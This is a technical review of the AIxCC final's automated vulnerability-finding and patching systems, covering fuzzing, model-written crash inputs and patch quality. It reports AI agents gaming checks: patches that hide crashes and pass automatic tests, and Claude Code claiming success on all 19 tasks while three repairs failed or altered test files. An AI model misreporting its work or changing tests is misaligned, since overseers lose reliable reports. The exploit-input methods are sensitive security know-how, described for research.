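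Atlantis generates two kinds of input from a finished description: inputs that follow every rule, to get deep into the program, and inputs that deliberately break a rule, such as a number's permitted range, to provoke a crash. It mutates whole fields, and may replace a number with the largest value that fits or a file name with a path that leads out of its folder. Atlantis keeps these inputs in a separate pool because recovering the fields from an arbitrary string of bytes is hard. It also adds any input that reaches new code to the main corpus, where the ordinary fuzzer can change it further.

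Artiphishell's models wrote grammars for Nautilus, an existing fuzzer that builds inputs from grammar rules. RoboDuck used decoders written in Python.

A dictionary is simpler than a format description. It lists words and values, such as the header names in a web request, that the fuzzer inserts at random places in the input. Artiphishell, BugBuster and Lacrosse extracted these entries from the code with conventional tools. Atlantis asked a model to write a separate dictionary for each function that looked worth testing, and the fuzzer used only the dictionaries for functions that the current input had reached.

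The model supplied three kinds of entry: values that the function compares with its input, strings that often trigger bugs, and well-formed text that a parser should accept. Atlantis asked for the compared values several times and kept only those that appeared in every answer. If a model listed "Host" and "User-Agent" in every answer but "Referer" in just one, Atlantis dropped "Referer" because the model had probably made it up.

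In the final, this component produced six crash inputs, none of which passed verification. Kim and colleagues conclude that helping a fuzzer with single functions requires a deeper understanding of the surrounding program. Another likely reason for the poor result is that the component overlapped with the fuzzers, which already collect the values that a program compares.

### Extra feedback and directed fuzzing

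IJON, a fuzzing method from 2020, lets a person add annotations to a program that report progress which coverage misses. In `read_name`, for example, an annotation on `len` could make the fuzzer keep any input with a longer name than all previous ones. Artiphishell was the only finalist to have a model write such annotations. Zhang and colleagues don't report what the annotations contributed. Artiphishell and Atlantis also altered the Java sanitizers to guide the fuzzer more strongly towards valid PoVs.

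Directed fuzzing concentrates on inputs that come close to a chosen place in the code, which suits a delta scan because the changed lines are obvious targets. Bullseye, Atlantis's directed fuzzer for C, uses a language model to pick one line from each block of changes as a target. In a full scan, the target comes from a static-analysis alert. Before fuzzing begins, Bullseye calculates how far each piece of code is from the target and marks landmarks across the program. It then spends more time on seeds that get close to the target or pass many landmarks. Favoring seeds that pass many landmarks helps it try several routes, since the shortest one may not reach the target.

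Kim and colleagues compared Bullseye with AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, on 11 targets from earlier rounds, with five nine-hour runs on each. Bullseye found its first crash sooner on seven targets and found more distinct crashes on nine. Most of the targets were too easy to show a clear difference, as both fuzzers took less than 14 minutes on average to find a crash on nine of them. The clearest gain was on a target in the image library libtiff, where Bullseye found a crash in four of five runs and AFL++ found none.

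Atlantis had two bug finders besides the one for C, and each used a different form of directed fuzzing. Multilang, which handled C and Java, scored each seed by how many lines it reached on the path to a possible bug that a model had flagged. Because the model could be wrong, Multilang chose only half of its seeds by this score. It chose a quarter from the seeds that had reached at least one of those lines, and the last quarter at random from the whole corpus.

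The Java bug finder targeted sinks, the program's sensitive operations. CodeQL first removed sinks that an attacker could not influence, such as those that always receive the same text. This cut hundreds or thousands of sinks to fewer than 100 in 95% of the team's test cases. The fuzzer then worked on up to 15 sinks at a time and spent twice as long on those connected with a code change or an alert.

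BugBuster tracked only the parts of a program that can lead to a sensitive operation.

A team can also save effort by dropping harnesses that never reach the changed code. Static analysis can identify them, but it took several hours on the database SQLite3 and wrongly ruled out useful harnesses in curl. Atlantis therefore began with a quick test that needed no language model. It compiled each harness before and after the change, with settings that make the compiler delete unreachable code. If the two programs were identical, the harness could not reach the change. Slower analysis continued while the fuzzers ran.

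The competition provides little evidence that directed fuzzing helped. Atlantis and BugBuster used it, but in delta scans they found no vulnerability that every system without it had missed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models did most of the targeting in these scans, by reading the code change and writing an input for it. Directed fuzzing may still have helped the two systems find some vulnerabilities sooner, since this comparison does not measure speed.

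### Concolic execution

Atlantis was the only system with concolic execution, which took a great deal of engineering to build. Team Atlanta had hoped to use existing tools but found that even the leading ones were not ready for large programs. The team tested SymCC, a concolic execution engine for C and C++, on 411 OSS-Fuzz projects in those languages, and it could compile only 250. After the team's repairs, it could compile 409.

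Library functions caused another difficulty because SymCC follows input bytes only through code that it has compiled. When a program receives data through a function such as `recv`, which reads from a network connection, SymCC treats the bytes as fixed values and cannot calculate which input would make the program take the other branch.

The developers built a tool that finds such functions. It runs the program on two different inputs, such as AAAA and BBBB, and compares the conditions the engine recorded. If the condition at the same branch contains the fixed value A in one run and B in the other, a function before that branch has kept the engine from tracking the input. The tool repeats the AAAA run to filter out differences that arise by chance, such as memory addresses. A language model then writes a short Python description of what the function does to its data, and the tool repeats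 the comparison to check whether the fixed values are gone.

This produced usable descriptions of 13 functions. The model's first versions were often wrong and people had to correct them, so the team used the tool only before the competition.

For Java, the team wrote a new engine that follows the input inside the Java interpreter. In a test on an image library, the engine started from the corpus of a one-hour fuzzing session and raised branch coverage by about 9.5%. One of the new branches required passing a check on a table's number in a JPEG file. The fuzzer had repeatedly failed this check, but the solver needed to change only the bytes that determined the number. The engine can also use the solver to find the largest array that the earlier conditions allow the program to create, which is a direct way to make the program run out of memory.

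Multilang's concolic component for C produced only two of Atlantis's 118 verified crash inputs (1.7%) in the final. The ordinary fuzzer also succeeded on both harnesses where the concolic component did. Kim and colleagues don't give separate figures for the Java engine.

### Results by component

The same log data show which component produced each of the 118 inputs.

| Component of Atlantis | Use of language models during the final | Verified crash inputs | Share |
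|---|---|---|---|
| Multilang: ordinary fuzzer | None | 58 | 49.2% |
| Multilang: seeds supplied with the challenge | None | 9 | 7.6% |
| Multilang: concolic execution | None | 2 | 1.7% |
| Multilang: dictionaries | Low | 0 | 0% |
| Multilang: Testlang | Medium | 8 | 6.8% |
| Multilang: agents | High | 7 | 5.9% |
| Bug finder for C | Seeds and mutations | 18 | 15.3% |
| Bug finder for Java | Seeds, dictionaries and agents | 15 | 12.7% |
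| Unknown | – | 1 | 0.8% |

Components that called no model produced 69 of the 118 inputs, or 58%. This figure doesn't show how many vulnerabilities Atlantis would have found without models, because the logs record only the component that made the final input. If a model wrote a seed that got past a difficult check and the ordinary fuzzer then changed one byte and caused a crash, the logs would list only the fuzzer. Kim and colleagues say they saw discoveries by one component lead to later finds by another throughout the competition.

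The figures also count inputs, and many inputs triggered the same bug. Atlantis had 43 scoring PoVs, far fewer than 118. One harness for libexif, a library that reads photo metadata, accounts for 18 of the inputs, although the organisers planted only two vulnerabilities in that project. Some logs were cut short.

Counting by harness avoids most of the repetition. Among harnesses with at least one verified input, the ordinary fuzzer was the only successful component on 21 of 35 for C and 2 of 13 for Java. Testlang alone succeeded on one harness, which reads certificates. The ordinary fuzzer may have used model-written seeds here too, but the difference between C and Java is large and also appears when no model is involved.

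### Fuzzing without a language model

Zhang and colleagues measured more directly what fuzzing can do alone. Their fuzzing-only experiment found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, using 16 cores and up to six hours per harness. It ran Multilang's ordinary fuzzer with the build settings from the final. A run stopped early if the fuzzer had found every vulnerability planted in that harness. The three rounds took 8,906 processor-hours in total.

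The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 vulnerabilities in C (75%) but only 4 of the 23 in Java (17%).

The C figure is partly due to the choice of challenges. Wireshark, systemd and the network proxy Shadowsocks contained 21 of the 40 C vulnerabilities, and the organisers had deliberately made most of those 21 easy to trigger.

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for the poor result in Java. Java programs often expect input with a complicated structure, such as XML, which random changes soon break. The seeds that OSS-Fuzz supplies for Java projects are also worse. Many of the planted Java vulnerabilities made the program hang or run out of memory instead of crashing, and one harness for the document library PDFBox reached six of these. Once a fuzzer finds a hang that is easy to reach, it keeps hitting it and rarely gets to the code behind it.

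Java sanitizers are also harder to trigger. A C program with AddressSanitizer stops as soon as it writes outside a buffer, whatever the bytes are. Jazzer reports a command injection only if specific text reaches the sensitive operation. Kim and colleagues tested this on 42 Java vulnerabilities from their own collection, giving the fuzzer eight hours and more than 100 cores per harness. It reached the vulnerable operation in 31 cases but triggered the vulnerability in only 15. In nine of the other 16, the input had to satisfy complex conditions or follow a particular format, such as an XML document that passes the program's checks and contains the attack.

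The baseline of 34 is easier to reach than a competition result in one respect, because the researchers ran only harnesses they knew to be worth running. Wireshark alone had 47 harnesses. But Zhang and colleagues note that longer runs, another fuzzer or the seeds some teams had collected privately might have found more.

The baseline experiment also used little computing by the competition's standards. It used half of what Atlantis's developers planned for a single challenge, which was about 1,500 cores over the twelve hours of a full scan, or 18,000 core-hours, shared among all the system's components. The finalists and the baseline each triggered some vulnerabilities that the other missed, but more fuzzing without a model might have reached a few of those that only the finalists triggered.

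## How language models find vulnerabilities and write crash inputs

The fuzzing-only experiment missed 29 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. The finalists also looked for these with a language model, which reads the code, picks out a likely bug and writes an input meant to trigger it. The system then runs that input, which counts only if the sanitizer reports an error, as with an input from a fuzzer.

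According to Zhang and colleagues, five teams built agents that write crash inputs. BugBuster had no such agent and relied on fuzzing. Lacrosse made a list of suspected bugs but used it only for writing patches.

| System | Source of suspects | How it narrowed the list | What the input-writing agent received besides code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Models, CodeQL, lists of dangerous functions | Choice by agents, reachability check | Call paths, coverage, logs, debugger, advice on vulnerability types |
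| Buttercup | No separate list | – | Advice on vulnerability types |
| RoboDuck | Models, Infer | Ranking by the model's confidence | Coverage, logs, debugger |
| FuzzingBrain | Models | Choice by models | Call paths, logs, advice on vulnerability types |
| Artiphishell | Models, CodeQL, Semgrep | Weighted vote across tools and models | Call paths, coverage, logs, debugger, advice on vulnerability types |
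| Lacrosse | Models | Weighted vote across several models | No such agent |

### Listing and filtering suspects

A suspect is a place in the code and a claim about what could go wrong there. For `read_name`, the claim would be that `memcpy` can copy more than 16 bytes into `name`. Static analysers produce suspects quickly, and a model can find more by reading the source.

Lists of dangerous functions work best for Java. Most Java vulnerabilities that the sanitizers detect involve a call to one of a limited set of functions, such as those that start another program or open a network connection. C has no comparably short list, because almost any line that handles memory can contain a bug.

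Each suspect can take many model calls to investigate, so the systems had to choose which ones to pursue. In full scans, FuzzingBrain used static analysis to find the functions a harness could reach, which typically cut thousands of candidates to a manageable number. A model then ranked these by how likely they were to contain a vulnerability.

Atlantis included a Java tool that looked for a route from the harness to each dangerous call. Kim and colleagues first tried to trace the input data along the whole route with Joern, a code-analysis program. Joern follows data through at most four nested calls by default, and raising the limit usually made it run out of time or memory. For dangerous calls beyond that depth, the tool therefore checked only which functions call which. This produces many routes that no real input can take, and the team relied on the language model to recognise them.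 To keep the prompts short, the tool used only the shortest route, which is sometimes the wrong one.

RoboDuck's filter used the probabilities behind a model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word, before it produces one. Suppose a model that can only answer "yes" or "no" says that two suspected bugs are real, with a probability of 95% for the first "yes" and 55% for the second. The system can then investigate the first bug sooner. This takes little computation because the model doesn't have to write out an assessment. RoboDuck gave the agent that classified suspected bugs a tool for getting these probabilities.

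Artiphishell and Lacrosse used weighted votes instead, in which a warning from one high-weight source can outrank a warning shared by several low-weight sources. Weighted voting helps most when the sources make different mistakes. If several models misread a check in the same way, adding their votes only makes the error look more certain. Zhang and colleagues describe the filters but do not compare their accuracy.

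### Writing an input and trying again

FuzzingBrain's basic strategy for delta scans uses a prompt that contains the code change, the source of the harness, and advice on the errors that the sanitizer can report (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*). The prompt also states that the change introduces a vulnerability, although the organisers had planted none in some of the delta scans.

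The model replies with a Python script. FuzzingBrain runs the script to create an input, then runs the harness once on that input. If the sanitizer reports an error, the system submits the input. Otherwise, it sends the program's output back to the model and asks for another attempt. According to the team's paper, this feedback also includes the functions and branches the input reached, with a few lines of surrounding code. Zhang and colleagues don't list coverage among the information FuzzingBrain's agents received, so this coverage feedback may not have been active in the final.

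The basic strategy gives each model up to five attempts before moving to the next, so five models can make up to 25 attempts within the default limit of 30 minutes. A more advanced version asks for five inputs per attempt and gives the model the full source of every changed function. It also asks about one type of vulnerability at a time and works through up to 20 call paths from the harness to the changed code.

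Atlantis's Java tool measures how close each attempt comes. Kim and colleagues illustrate the tool with a simplified challenge based on the automation server Jenkins. The input must start with the number 13, stored in four bytes, and contain three strings separated by zero bytes. It must also supply a header value whose SHA-256 hash matches that of a certain phrase. A fuzzer can't recover the phrase from its hash, but the phrase is in the source code, so a model can copy it into the input.

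The tool runs each input under a debugger with a breakpoint at every location on the route. It scores the input by dividing the number of the last location reached by the total number of locations plus one. On a route with four locations, an input that gets to the second scores 2/5, or 0.4. One that reaches the dangerous call without causing an error scores 0.8, and only a working PoV scores 1. The tool also tells the model between which two locations the input went wrong. Four models take turns improving the best input so far, and the tool stops after a round in which none of them gets further. Between rounds, it gives a model the complete files along the route to identify which parts are needed, because the shortest route may leave out the code that sets an important variable.

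An experiment with another system suggests how much it helps to run the inputs. *Co-RedTeam* (2026) reports that a group of agents had a 59.1% success rate on Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises. The rate fell to 17.5% when the researchers removed the feedback from running code. These exercises differ from the AIxCC challenges, but the finalists' agents relied on the same kind of feedback to correct their mistakes.

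### Reaching the code, then triggering the fault

Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell split the work between two agents. The first writes an input that reaches the suspect code, and the second changes it so that the code fails. In `read_name`, the first agent would need to include the letter N and make the record long enough to pass the size check. The second would need to set the stated length above 16. Coverage or a debugger can show partial progress towards reaching the code, but the sanitizer usually reports only whether the input made it fail.

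In 16 of the 42 Java cases that Kim and colleagues tested, the fuzzer reached the vulnerable operation but did not trigger the vulnerability. The team built ExpKit for these cases. It gives a language model the input that reached the operation, the chain of function calls at that point, the source files involved and a description of the vulnerability type. The model returns a modified input.

ExpKit triggered 13 of the 16, six of them with a single query to OpenAI's o1-preview. The other three needed several rounds of work and tools that ExpKit did not have. In four of the 16 cases, the fuzzer had produced so many inputs reaching the operation that it never concentrated on the promising ones. To avoid this, ExpKit groups the inputs by their chain of calls and always chooses from the group it has tried least.

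The 81% success rate was measured at places where the team already knew there was a vulnerability. In a new project, most of the potentially dangerous calls that a fuzzer reaches are harmless, so a much smaller share of ExpKit's queries would lead to a proof of vulnerability (PoV).

### Two designs: RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain

Theori built RoboDuck around a list of suspected bugs. Agents add entries to the list, filter them, write inputs for them and produce patches. RoboDuck also uses the list to assess static-analysis alerts and link related submissions. In a delta scan, two agents read the code change in parallel. One sees only the files that the compiler uses, to avoid distractions, and the other sees the complete change in case something important was left out. Agents can use what others have found about a bug, but a mistake in the list can affect every later step.

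FuzzingBrain is much less centralized. Its 23 strategies are separate Python scripts, and a language model wrote over 90% of the system's code. Sheng and colleagues explain that ten of the strategies look for vulnerabilities and the other 13 write patches. Of the ten, two are for delta scans, six for full scans, one for static-analysis alerts and one for challenges without a harness. They run in parallel, so the rest continue if one crashes or takes a wrong approach, but they duplicate much of each other's work.

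The final doesn't show which design was better. RoboDuck had slightly more scoring PoVs, even though it stopped making progress after the fourth of the seven phases.

### How fuzzers and models exchanged inputs

All five teams with input-writing agents passed the agents' inputs to their fuzzers, including those that caused no crash. For example, a model might write a 40-byte record for `read_name` with a stated length of 16, which just fits in the buffer. The record causes no crash, but any stated length from 17 to 38 would. If the fuzzer replaces the length byte with a random value, it has about a one in twelve chance of causing the overflow.

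FuzzingBrain saves failed inputs in libFuzzer's seed folder. Its strategies produce so many that it deletes each file after ten minutes, assuming that recent attempts are more relevant. Atlantis's Java tool also turns all its intermediate attempts into seeds.

The fuzzers in Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell also gave the agents coverage data and inputs that had reached suspect code without triggering a fault. ExpKit took such inputs from the fuzzer and sent the model's versions back to a special fuzzing stage, which ignored coverage because the input had already reached the suspect code. ExpKit then shared the results with all the other fuzzers.

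### What the systems found beyond fuzzing alone

Together, the finalists found 22 planted vulnerabilities that the fuzzing-only baseline missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Six of the systems each found between 7 and 16 of these 22. The finalists found 54 planted vulnerabilities in all, so they must have found 32 of the 34 that the baseline found.

Of the 22 vulnerabilities that the systems found and the baseline fuzzer missed, 15 were in delta scans. The organisers had planted 30 vulnerabilities in delta scans and 33 in full scans, so the systems' extra finds made up half of those in delta scans but only about a fifth of those in full scans. The baseline fuzzer did not use the code change in a delta scan, while a model could read it and work out what input would reach the new code.

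Zhang and colleagues identify three abilities behind the extra finds. The first is reading a code change and writing an input that targets it. In two of the curl challenges, the program reached the vulnerable code through a function pointer, a variable that holds the address of the function to call. Static tools often fail to identify the function in such a call because its name doesn't appear there, but the systems still worked out how to reach the bug.

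Models could also produce input in complicated formats. Triggering one Java vulnerability required a valid Excel spreadsheet that made the program contact a network address the attacker chose. An Excel file is a compressed archive of XML documents, so almost any random change to its bytes produces a file that the program rejects. A script can build the XML and then compress it into a valid file.

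The third ability is solving logical conditions that give a fuzzer no sign of progress. In one vulnerability planted in an archive library, the program cleaned up a file's path before decoding its URL-encoded name, so an encoded instruction to move up a folder passed through the cleanup and took effect after decoding. A model that notices the wrong order can write the encoded name directly. A fuzzer would have to assemble the whole sequence by chance, because it can't distinguish most partial versions from ordinary file names. Other vulnerabilities among the 22 involved regular expressions, compressed data or arithmetic conditions.

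### What neither route found

Neither the baseline nor any finalist found the remaining seven vulnerabilities. The two in C are the curl bugs described earlier, which were hidden behind chains of transformations such as encryption. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model's errors accumulate over such a chain. If it gets each of five steps right 80% of the time, it gets all five right only 33% of the time. A Python script can carry out the encryption exactly, but the model still has to choose the right key, settings and order of steps. A mistake usually produces meaningless data that doesn't show which step was wrong. The researchers suggest giving models tools to check each step separately.

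The other five were in Java. Zhang and colleagues trace them to the PDFBox harness, which led to four planted hangs and two planted memory failures, so someone apparently found one of the six. One easily reached hang kept the fuzzer from reaching the code containing two of the others. Different hangs also produce nearly identical reports, so the systems tended to treat them as the same bug and discard the later ones.

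A system could have patched the first hang in its own copy of the program and continued fuzzing the code behind it. None tried this, although all seven had components for writing patches. Atlantis's path-based Java tool didn't help either, because its full scans excluded hangs and memory failures, which too many lines of code could cause. The tool considered these bugs only when a model had flagged them in a code change.

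### How much of the credit belongs to the models

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 22 extra finds largely to language models. They reason that nearly every team had invested in model-based generation, while few had added other improvements to ordinary fuzzing. This alone is weak evidence, because a popular method can be ineffective. Without tests that remove single components, the case for the models depends on comparisons between systems that differed in many ways.

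The FuzzingBrain comparison is the most useful of these. FuzzingBrain's fuzzers ran with standard settings, yet the system found at least seven vulnerabilities that the baseline missed. The main alternative explanation is computing power, because FuzzingBrain used about 100 machines with 32 to 192 processor cores each. More cores could explain some of the finds, but they don't help much with a condition that random changes to an input almost never satisfy.

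BugBuster had no agent for writing crash inputs, yet it must be among the six systems that found 7 to 16 vulnerabilities beyond the baseline, because Lacrosse found only one planted vulnerability. BugBuster's models wrote seeds, but it also had several conventional additions to ordinary fuzzing. The results of the final don't show which of these led to the extra finds, though the discovery points by language give some evidence.

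| System | Agent for writing crash inputs | Discovery points in C | Discovery points in Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Yes | 52.6 | 27.0 |
| Buttercup | Yes | 31.0 | 21.3 |
| RoboDuck | Yes | 22.7 | 31.6 |
| FuzzingBrain | Yes | 22.6 | 29.7 |
| Artiphishell | Yes | 31.4 | 16.5 |
| BugBuster | No | 49.1 | 21.1 |
| Lacrosse | No | 1.5 | 0.0 |

RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, which added little except language models to ordinary fuzzing, scored highest in Java, where the baseline had done poorly. BugBuster came second in C, where the baseline had done well. These results would be expected if models helped most where fuzzing was weak, but breakdowns in some systems make the pattern less clear. Atlantis failed on every challenge from the Java library Apache POI, which contained seven planted vulnerabilities, and RoboDuck stalled and then missed many of the later C challenges.

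Language models were therefore probably responsible for most of the 22, especially where an input had to meet a condition that is readable in the code but hard for a fuzzer to guess. The competition data don't show how much was due to the agents that wrote crash inputs and how much to the simpler components that wrote seeds.

*CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems on 39 known vulnerabilities from AIxCC full scans. Each system used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than any model in the competition, and had four hours, 12 processor cores and up to $100 of model use per challenge. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which can read code and run its own inputs, found 32 of the vulnerabilities. Atlantis, the competition's winner, has a much larger collection of tools and found 25. When both used the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro instead, Claude Code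 found 29 and Atlantis found 21.

The comparison put Atlantis at a disadvantage because its developers had planned for over a hundred times as many cores. With Claude, four of the seven vulnerabilities separating the two systems were in Shadowsocks. That project has five nearly identical overflows that differ only in their line numbers, so a system that treats them as duplicates loses four finds. The test included neither delta scans nor PDFBox, which has hidden hangs.

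The third system, the researchers' own CODE-AUGUR, found 33 vulnerabilities and uses the fuzzer differently from the other two. When its agent decides that code is safe, it writes the assumption behind that decision into the program as an automatic check, which the fuzzer then tries to violate. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with the colour-management library Little CMS. An input can declare 13 colour channels for a colour space that has only one, and the program later reads past the end of a four-byte value. The library appears to compare the two formats, but it lets a wildcard format through, which an agent can easily overlook. A fuzzer struggles to build a file valid enough to reach the bad read. A check that the two channel counts match gives it an easier target, because the mismatch arises well before the memory error. Claude Code nevertheless found one of the two Little CMS vulnerabilities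 in the test without such checks, while Atlantis found neither.

With Claude, CODE-AUGUR found 59 vulnerabilities in these challenges, including bugs that nobody had planted. The agent found 29 by reading the code. The fuzzer revealed another 21 by violating the agent's assumptions, and ordinary fuzzing found the other nine.

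## How patches are written and checked

Once a system had a crash input, it could start on the repair. All seven finalists had a language model write the patch and then tested it with ordinary tools, much as they did with crash inputs. The checks are weaker for patches because no automatic test can show that a patch is right.

### The patching loop

Zhang and colleagues found the same basic loop in every system. The patching agent starts with the PoV and the sanitizer's report. In some systems it first looks for the root cause, the mistake in the code that made the crash possible. The model then writes a patch, and the system applies it, rebuilds the program, replays the PoV and runs the project's own tests, though BugBuster skipped those tests. If a step fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

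In `read_name`, the sanitizer's report points to the `memcpy` call, and the missing length check belongs just above it. In a larger program, the mistake may be far from the crash. For example, one function may free memory but keep a pointer to it, and another may crash much later when it uses that pointer. Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell therefore had separate components for root-cause analysis. All except Atlantis also compared several PoVs for the same bug, which can show what the crashes have in common.

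A Java program that hangs usually leaves no stack trace to start from. Atlantis therefore replayed the proof of vulnerability (PoV) and recorded the call stack 30 times during the hang, because functions that keep appearing are probably in or near the endless loop. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes this and the rest of Atlantis's patching component.

The model also needs the right surrounding code. Team Atlanta's *Teaching LLMs to Retrieve* describes running the coding agent Aider 20 times on a semifinal challenge based on Nginx. Only five of the patches compiled, but 18 of 20 did when the team added two missing type definitions to the prompt. Atlantis later used a fine-tuned version of the open-weight model Llama to fetch such code.

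A patch file lists the lines to remove and add, along with their positions, and language models often get these details wrong. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that patches are better when the model returns new code and ordinary software computes the differences from the original.

Each attempt requires a new build, which took between 16 seconds and eight minutes for the projects in the final. Atlantis reused the results of earlier builds where it could. In tests on OSS-Fuzz projects in C, this cut the average build time by 55%.

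### A patch that hides the crash

Suppose the PoV for `read_name` is a record with a stated length of 200. Either of these patches stops the crash:

```c
/* Patch A: hides the crash */
-    char name[16];
+    char name[200];

/* Patch B: removes the cause */
     size_t len = data[1];
+    if (len > sizeof name) return;
```

Both versions compile, no longer crash on the PoV, and still read Bob's record correctly. But patch A only makes the buffer large enough for this one input, so a record with a stated length of 201 to 255 still overflows it. Patch B rejects every name that doesn't fit.

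A second PoV with a stated length of 255 would expose patch A, and a short fuzzing run on the patched program probably would too. Neither would catch a third version that uses `>=` instead of `>`. That version is safe but rejects 16-byte names, which the original program accepted, so only a test with a name of that length would reveal the change.

Patch A and the `>=` version pass all of the system's automatic checks, but both are semantically incorrect because one leaves the vulnerability in place and the other changes the program's intended behavior.

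Atlantis submitted a patch of this kind for a Java program that crashed while parsing JSON data. The patch catches the error where the program calls the parser, then returns an empty result. The program no longer crashes, but the fault in the parser remains.

Several systems tried to prevent such patches. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* reproduces part of an Atlantis prompt that forbids the agent to change the harness or the tests, remove a feature to avoid the bug, or catch errors too broadly. An agent can follow such rules and still write the kind of patch they were meant to prevent, as with the JSON patch, which caught only one specific type of error. Atlantis and Artiphishell also had a model review finished patches, and Artiphishell fuzzed each patched program for five minutes.

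### One patcher or several

FuzzingBrain, BugBuster and Lacrosse each used one type of patching agent and varied how it ran. BugBuster tried 16 combinations of prompt contents and temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Lacrosse started with cheap models and moved to more expensive ones when the cheap ones failed.

Buttercup divided the work among four agents. The first explained the root cause, the second planned the repair in words, and the third wrote the code. When an attempt failed, the fourth worked out why and advised the others. Each agent had a narrower task and less to read than a single agent would, but a wrong diagnosis by the first could mislead the others. RoboDuck had one main patching agent, which could send questions about the code to another agent.

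Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, ran eight patching agents independently. Two were the open-source agents Aider and SWE-agent, and Team Atlanta built the other six. The team had first tried to build a single agent to handle every kind of bug, but that agent grew complicated and brittle, and often worked well on one type of vulnerability and poorly on others.

In the final, ten copies of these agents ran on four nodes. The nodes worked in parallel, while the agents on each node took turns, and the system kept the first patch that passed the checks. Agents that used the same model provider shared a node so that they would not compete for its rate limit. Some agents quickly produced bad patches, for example by deleting the faulty function, and these would often have been accepted first if all the agents had run at once. The team therefore gave the first turns to agents that had produced more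 correct patches in its own tests.

Artiphishell used two patcher designs, an agent that explored the code freely and a simpler patcher that relied on program analysis. It kept all the patches that passed, waited at least an hour, and prioritized those that stopped the most proofs of vulnerability (PoVs).

### Comparing the designs

Xu and colleagues, three of whom belonged to the FuzzingBrain team, compared patching designs under similar conditions. They built a single agent, a team of cooperating agents and a fixed workflow, which always performs the same steps in the same order. They also tested Claude Code. Each system had to repair 19 Java vulnerabilities from AIxCC delta scans, and received the PoV and the code change that had introduced each bug.

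| Design | Repairs with GPT-5 | Repairs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 | 10 |
| Single agent | 12 | 13 |
| Cooperating agents | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Code | – | 16 |

Claude Code did best, but a lead of three tasks out of 19 is not strong evidence. The three purpose-built designs performed almost equally with GPT-5. The cooperating agents repaired five fewer bugs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with GPT-5, so their result depended heavily on the model.

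The designs differed more clearly in how heavily they used language models. For most repairs, Claude Code read and wrote between 100,000 and 370,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The fixed workflow with GPT-5 needed about 3,000 to 30,000. The cooperating agents repaired most bugs in five to eight calls, but the hardest bug they repaired took 60.

Claude Code reported success on all 19 tasks, but when the researchers ran the full tests, they found that three of its repairs failed or had altered the test files. One failure was in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. A function that counted the colons in a network address started every search from the beginning, so it kept finding the first colon and never finished. Claude Code stopped before fixing the hang. The cooperating agents with GPT-5 fixed it by starting each search just after the previous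 colon.

Kim, Min and colleagues tested PatchIsland, their name for Atlantis's patching component, on 92 vulnerabilities that the organisers released after the competition. This set is larger than the 63 planted in the scored final. PatchIsland repaired 84 of the 92, while Buttercup's patcher repaired 57 and RoboDuck's 16. (The paper swaps the last two figures in places, but its table and introduction agree on 57 for Buttercup.)

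RoboDuck's result of 16 probably understates its ability, because the researchers had to separate its patcher from the rest of the system. In the final, the complete system earned points for 20 patches with fewer known bugs to work on.

The same paper gives only modest support for using many agents. Five of Atlantis's agents each tried to repair all 92 vulnerabilities alone, with five runs apiece. Individually they repaired between 72 and 84, and together they covered 87. The two best agents together matched the full ensemble, though only with repeated runs. The ensemble's clearer advantage was reliability. In the final, one agent stopped because a code-navigation tool failed to start and another reached its rate limit, but the remaining agents still produced patches.

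Prism, one of the two best systems, has separate groups of agents for analysis, patching and evaluation. *Prism* (2026) reports 77 repairs on 92 AIxCC vulnerabilities, seven fewer than the PatchIsland paper, which counted a vulnerability as repaired if any of five runs succeeded. In 21 cases, the code that needed fixing was not in the chain of calls leading to the crash. Prism repaired 13 of these, and the next best system repaired about eight. This suggests that exploring the code carefully helps when the crash report points to the wrong place.

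Xu and colleagues counted a repair as successful if it stopped the PoV and passed the project's tests. The PatchIsland experiment used the same standard, by which patch A counts as a success.

### How many passing patches are wrong

Zhang and colleagues showed how much this matters in a patching experiment on the 63 planted vulnerabilities, with a working PoV for each. They tested Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a fairly simple agent from Atlantis that searches the code and writes patches. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and had three runs per vulnerability with up to three patches per run.

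| Agent | Passed the automatic checks | Semantically incorrect | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |

MultiRetrieval would have scored 57 out of 63 (90%) on the automatic checks alone, almost the same as PatchIsland's 84 out of 92 (91%). After two experts reviewed the patches, MultiRetrieval's score fell to 49%. PatchIsland used newer models and more agents, so its share of bad patches may be lower, but its 91% is best read as an upper limit.

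Manual review was more expensive than the model calls, which cost $222 for MultiRetrieval and $120 for Claude Code. The review took one person a week for each.

Most of the correct repairs were for textbook mistakes, such as a missing bounds check or an unsafe setting in an XML parser. Together, the two agents correctly repaired 36 vulnerabilities. Their incorrect patches failed in several ways:

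- **Hiding the symptom.** For some endless loops, the agents added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions and left the faulty condition alone.
- **Fixing only part of the bug.** In the web server library Mongoose, the sanitizer's report named the original source files, but the build used a combined copy of them. The agents repaired the named files and missed the copy.
- **Changing what the program does.** An archive library needed a check that a link did not point outside the target folder. One patch also rewrote relative links as absolute ones, so they would break if someone moved the folder.
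- **Adding a new bug.** One patch removed a call that released memory, which caused a leak.

Some repairs also required specialist knowledge. In Wireshark, one function returns the length stated in a packet, and another returns the length of the data actually received. The agents confused the two in their patches, which matters because an attacker controls the stated length.

### How the finalists' patches compare

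The organisers reviewed the finalists' patches by hand, which gives a similar measure for the complete systems.

| System | PoVs used in the last check | Patches counted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | All known | 37 | 83.8% |
| Buttercup | Up to 15 per sanitizer | 24 | 79.2% |
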